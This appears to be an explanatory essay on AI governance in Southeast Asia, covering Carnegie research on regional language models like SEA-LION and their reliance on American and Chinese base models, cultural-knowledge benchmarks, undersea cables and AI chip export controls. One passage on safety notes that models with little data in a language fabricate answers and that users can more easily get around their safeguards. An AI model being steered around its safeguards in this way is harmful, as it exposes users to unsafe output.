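In December 2025, Vietnam became the first country in Southeast Asia to adopt an AI law, which takes effect in stages over four years from March 2026. Like the EU's law, it classifies AI systems by risk, but it has fewer categories and is based more on a system's impact than on its use. In February, Indonesia expected to issue presidential regulations within months, while Malaysia and Singapore still relied on voluntary frameworks.

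Brookings' *AI safety governance the Southeast Asian way* fairly describes the region's approach as "context-aware", citing multilingual models and inclusive policymaking as examples. But by Fulcrum's account, most of the principles behind the region's frameworks still come from international bodies, the EU and the United States. Governments have mainly adapted how they classify risks and who enforces the rules. Noor and Manantan had called for a more ambitious change, which was to rethink concepts such as privacy.

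## Carnegie work on language models, cables and chips

In 2022, Noor asked whether a community could refuse to have its language collected. At the time, few people outside computer science had used a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By the end of 2024, developers in Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam had released dozens of models for their own languages.

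In *Speaking in Code*, Noor and Kanitroj (2025) asked how these models affect the region's standing in AI. Binya Kanitroj was then a research assistant in Carnegie's Asia Program. The two call their approach sociotechnical, meaning they study a technology together with the people, institutions and history around it. So a good part of the paper is about schools and national languages.

### Building a model or borrowing one

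A developer who wants a Thai chatbot needs a base model, a general model that developers adapt for particular languages or tasks. To train one from scratch, the developer has a program predict missing or upcoming words in an enormous amount of text, and adjusts millions or billions of numerical settings, called parameters, until the predictions improve. This takes a lot of computing power. It is cheaper to fine-tune a base model that someone else has released, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset such as Thai questions and answers. The fine-tuned model keeps most of what the base model learned, including from text that the developer fine-tuning it has never seen.

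Noor and Kanitroj counted 35 models made for Southeast Asia between 2020 and 2024. Of these, 21 came out in 2024, according to Noor's June 2025 article in the Taipei Times. The count is not a good measure of use. When the paper was written, 282 people had starred SEA-LION, the best-known regional model, on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with about 27,500 for Meta's LLaMA 3.

Most of the developers had fine-tuned foreign models. Until 2022 all the base models were American. The French company Mistral then became popular, and in 2024 Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, served as the base for five of the year's 21 models, or about a quarter. Over the whole period, 18 of the 35 used American designs, mostly from Meta and Google. These figures slightly overstate the dependence, because they count architectures, the blueprints of models, as well as trained models. The Malaysian model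 MaLLaM used an American blueprint, but its developers trained it from scratch on 90 billion tokens of Malaysian text that volunteers had helped to gather. (A token is the unit of text a model handles, often a word or part of one.)

SEA-LION, the region's flagship model, also began from scratch. AI Singapore, a national research programme, released it in December 2023 after training it on a trillion tokens. The Carnegie Endowment paper gives the mix as 64 per cent English and 13 per cent Southeast Asian languages, with the rest Chinese and computer code. Meta's LLaMA 2 had less than 0.5 per cent Southeast Asian text. AI Singapore also wanted to avoid copyrighted material, which a developer can't do by fine-tuning a model whose maker won't disclose the training data.

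### Agency and a new dependence

Noor and Kanitroj see the local models as an expression of agency, here meaning the region's ability to bargain with larger powers. They argue, mostly on practical grounds, that engineers and officials who have built a model know what to demand of Google or OpenAI and when to push back. Such engineers and officials would also have more options if rivalry between the United States and China disrupted their suppliers.

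None of this requires Southeast Asia to win a race, and most of the developers told the authors they weren't trying to. Singapore's government takes the same view. Tan (2025), a senior minister of state, said in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* that SEA-LION is grounded in regional context and isn't competing on the global leaderboards.

Developers who want to escape the English and Western bias of the big models mostly have to start from those same models, which Noor and Kanitroj call a paradox. Meta, for instance, describes LLaMA as open, but outsiders can't readily inspect its training data and so can't tell what a local version inherits. Qwen may add a second bias if, as some critics think, its makers filtered it to suit the Chinese government. Noor and Kanitroj rightly add that Chinese text in any other model's training data could carry the same slant.

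They expected developers to depend on the big companies "at least in the early stages", but SEA-LION has since become more dependent on them. AI Singapore built its third version on models from Meta and Google. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (November 2025) reported a fourth version built on a Qwen model. Alibaba had trained that model on 36 trillion tokens, and the collaboration added 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. That is close to the roughly 130 billion tokens of such text in the first SEA-LION's data, but only about 0.3 per cent of what Alibaba had already used. Qwen's original data included some Southeast Asian text, and text added late in training can have more effect than its share suggests. Even so, Alibaba made most of the choices about what the model learned.

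The version AI Singapore released in May 2026 goes further. According to *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the developers started from a newer Qwen model, Qwen3.6-27B, and trained it to imitate a much larger one, also from Alibaba. They kept Qwen's tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens. This matters because Noor and Kanitroj had complained that popular tokenisers favour the Latin alphabet and split other scripts into more pieces, which makes those languages more expensive to process. AI Singapore had designed its own tokeniser for the first SEA-LION. Qwen's may now be good enough, but the region no longer controls that part of the model.

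Alibaba can't take back a model that AI Singapore has already downloaded, and AI Singapore hasn't tied itself to one supplier. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes a SEA-LION version built on Google's Gemma 3 that runs on a laptop, and GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists variants built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen. A developer that can choose between American and Chinese base models has some of the bargaining power Noor wants. It would lose much of that power if the big companies stopped releasing their models, because AI Singapore would then have to use ageing ones or go back to training from scratch, which would cost much more.

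### "Data are not knowledge"

Noor and Kanitroj think that even if a Southeast Asian government could pay to train a large model entirely at home, this would not guarantee that the model represented local ways of thinking. Noor made the same point in her *Taipei Times* article, writing that "data are not knowledge."

One of their examples is Balinese chronicles, which are valid records of the past in a tradition with no equivalent of the Western category of fiction. Readers used to Western history may take parts of them for myth, and a model trained mostly on English could translate a chronicle fluently but present it as legend. Colonial scholars did something similar to Javanese texts in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

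The Malay word for sovereignty, *kedaulatan*, raises a similar problem because it comes from *daulat*, an aura of power and authority that belongs to a ruler, whereas the English word usually brings to mind a state and its borders. Indigenous communities may have no words for greenhouse gas emissions, so researchers collecting climate data have to help invent some. The new words bring in outside explanations, which a model may then repeat as the community's own views.

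The examples are good, but the remedy is vague. The authors suggest that giving a model the context for a Balinese text might require more complex tokenisation. That looks like a mistake, since tokenisation only splits text into pieces. Training text annotated by people who know the tradition would be more useful.

The national languages are themselves political. Indonesian nationalists chose a form of Malay partly because it did not favour the country's largest ethnic groups, and it succeeded so well that it is now displacing smaller languages. By one assessment, 440 of Indonesia's more than 700 languages are endangered. A better Indonesian-language model may give Indonesia more agency abroad, but it may also put more pressure on speakers of Buginese. Even collecting everyday speech can skew a model. Singaporeans use Singlish, their colloquial English, mainly in social settings and seldom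 in official ones, so a Singlish dataset may lean against the establishment.

Noor and Kanitroj think education could be one of the best uses for local models. In Vietnam, schools' preference for Vietnamese has contributed to high failure and dropout rates among some minority pupils. A model in Sundanese, which is spoken in western Java, could help Indonesian children learn to read or do arithmetic before they switch to Indonesian or English. Noor and Kanitroj admit that this would reach only speakers of the larger local languages.

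### Testing the chatbots

An annex to the paper describes a small experiment. In November and December 2024, Noor and Kanitroj asked two chatbots, in English, Malay and Thai, "What is the relationship between language and culture?" The chatbots were ChatGPT and SeaLLM, a regional model from Alibaba's research arm that the pair chose because it was the easiest for a non-technical person to use.

ChatGPT and SeaLLM both answered the Malay question in Indonesian, a closely related language. ChatGPT also gave *rendang*, a dish Malaysians also regard as theirs, as an example of Indonesian food vocabulary. In Thai, SeaLLM mixed formal and informal words in the same sentence and produced some lines that made little sense. One, in the authors' translation, reads "Language with multiple languages and multiple cultures will create cultural diversity." ChatGPT gave much fuller answers to the English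 and Malay questions, and better examples in Thai.

The authors call the exercise simple, and it is weak evidence. They asked one question and did not score the answers, and a chatbot may reply differently the next time. The question is also so general that it hardly tests local knowledge. The result counts against the case for local models, because the American chatbot did better in languages for which Alibaba had specially built SeaLLM. But it fits the authors' warning that a regional label guarantees little.

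These results are now out of date, as is an older test the authors cite, in which ChatGPT failed to translate any of 30 English sentences into Sundanese. More recent results are mixed. In *BURMESE-SAN*, a February 2026 test of Burmese, commercial models scored highest overall, but open models tuned for the region, especially SEA-LION, narrowed the gap.

In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on whether one statement follows from another. Native speakers had checked the material, which came from eight Southeast Asian countries. All the models scored low, mainly because they lacked knowledge of the cultures. Step-by-step reasoning helped only a little, while models adapted to the region did better. This is the best evidence for Noor's distinction between fluency and knowledge, since reasoning can't supply a custom that is missing from a model's training data.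 Some of the researchers work at AI Singapore, which has an interest in showing that regional adaptation works. The test also covers a narrower kind of knowledge than a Balinese sense of history.

There is little evidence of any kind for most of the region's 1,200 or more languages. *DeepSEA* (October 2026), a benchmark that includes frontier models, reports that earlier tests concentrated on Indonesian, Vietnamese and Thai. It covers 12 languages, including smaller ones.

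### Recommendations, and what they mean by safety

Noor and Kanitroj want developers to work with historians and anthropologists, and to consult climate and labour specialists about the data centres and the workers who label data. They suggest learning from African developers who build models with local communities. They also want models that handle speech as well as text, because so much communication in the region depends on tone and gesture. They repeat the 2022 report's case for data trusts and cooperatives, but go further by calling refusal a community's right. They also want data ownership settled before anyone collects the data.

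The boldest recommendation is to question whether the region needs these models at all, which few papers on local AI do. The authors point out that many Southeast Asians expect a machine to speak their community's language fluently when they can't do so themselves. They ask whether the money would be better spent on teaching people. They don't estimate the cost of either option, and a Sundanese teaching model might serve both aims.

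Their remarks on safety concern everyday failures. A model with too little data in a language is more likely to make things up or give unsafe answers, and users can more easily get around its safeguards. The problem persists. AI Singapore warns that it has not aligned the May 2026 SEA-LION for safety, and it leaves that work to whoever uses the model. However, *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), a technical report from September, describes AI Singapore's new test of whether models recognise culturally inappropriate requests and answers.

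The authors also advise "AI safety-type organizations" in the region to "think deeply and build together" instead of moving fast. In both the paper and her April 2025 essay on AI competition, Noor is concerned with who controls the technology and who bears its burdens. Neither discusses AI escaping human control or causing a catastrophe.

### Undersea cables

In a December 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Noor examined the undersea cables that carry over 99 per cent of intercontinental data. Ships' anchors, earthquakes and slow permits all threaten them. In February 2023, faults in all five of Vietnam's international undersea cables cut its data flow by 75 per cent. Great-power rivalry is a further problem. The Chinese company HMN Tech made the lowest bid for a cable from Southeast Asia to Europe, but Washington intervened and an American supplier won. Noor pointed out that the United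 States had itself spied on internet traffic, so buying American would not remove the risk of surveillance. She also worried that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft increasingly own the cables as well as the services that run over them. She wanted governments to classify cables as critical infrastructure. She also wanted ASEAN to keep a public database of who owns them and to join the industry's protection committee, for an annual fee of about $2,800. *Subsea Communication Cables* (Noor 2025) returns to the colonial telegraph, which linked Southeast Asia to the world at the expense of its independence. The earlier paper describes how traders stripped the region's forests of gutta-percha, a tree resin used to insulate telegraph cables, almost to exhaustion. Noor thinks data could be exploited in the same way.

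### Chips and Malaysia's year as ASEAN chair

Dependence is a sharper problem with the chips used to train and run AI than with models, because a government can stop a shipment of chips more easily than it can recall a published model. Noor discussed this dependence in April 2025 in APLN's *AI Competition in Southeast Asia*. In its last days, the Biden administration had issued a framework that sorted countries into three tiers for the export of advanced AI chips and models. Close allies were in the first tier, and countries of concern and those under arms embargoes were in the third. Most ASEAN members, like most of the world, were in the second and could buy only up to a limit set by Washington.

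In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework. The essay's larger point, that Washington could decide how much computing power the region gets, did not depend on that rule.

Noor also doubted the region's rush to build data centres. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown that a strong model could need much less computing power than people assumed, which raised doubts about building ever more data centres in a region vulnerable to climate change. Worldwide demand for computing has kept growing since, so the economic part of this argument looks weaker now, but her objection that data centres use scarce water and energy still applies.

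In 2025 Malaysia chaired ASEAN under the theme "Inclusivity and Sustainability". Noor suggested first questioning both words, because people who are "included" join a system somebody else designed, and a data centre can be financially sustainable while it harms its surroundings. She wanted ASEAN to start from what people need and then ask whether technology could help. One of her examples came from Colombia, where engineers planned to automate a traditional style of embroidery. After working with the embroiderers, the engineers realised that automation would devalue and replace these workers, so they built a tool for trying out new patterns instead.

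Malaysia's term ended in December 2025. The AI projects its government had promoted included a regional network on AI safety. Such a network could take up Noor's questions, but safety bodies usually ask whether a system works as intended and does no harm, rather than whether it should be built at all, which the Colombian engineers had to ask.

Meanwhile, American pressure shifted to stopping chip smuggling. Fortune (2025) reported in March that Washington had asked Malaysia to track every shipment of Nvidia chips because it feared some were being sent on to China. In July, Malaysia began to require a permit to export or tranship advanced American AI chips. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that Malaysia used a clause in its own law that covers goods not on any control list. It is hard to say how much agency Malaysia showed.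 It wrote the rule itself, but Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025) linked the rule to reports that the United States planned to restrict shipments to Malaysia and Thailand.

Noor returned to the subject in an interview in May 2026, around the time of President Trump's visit to China. She found the signs of calmer US-China relations encouraging, but saw a deeper split over advanced technology. Washington had moved towards selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, but Beijing had not yet done its part to let the sales go ahead. She said the United States had accused Southeast Asian countries of being transit points for chips bound for China, and that the region still had to be careful about its position.

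The accusations had some basis. That same month, American authorities alleged that a Bangkok firm with ties to Thailand's national AI programme had helped divert billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia-powered servers, according to Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war*. In June, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport opened a consignment of 72 servers declared as computer parts and found about $13 million worth of advanced AI chips due for re-export, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026).
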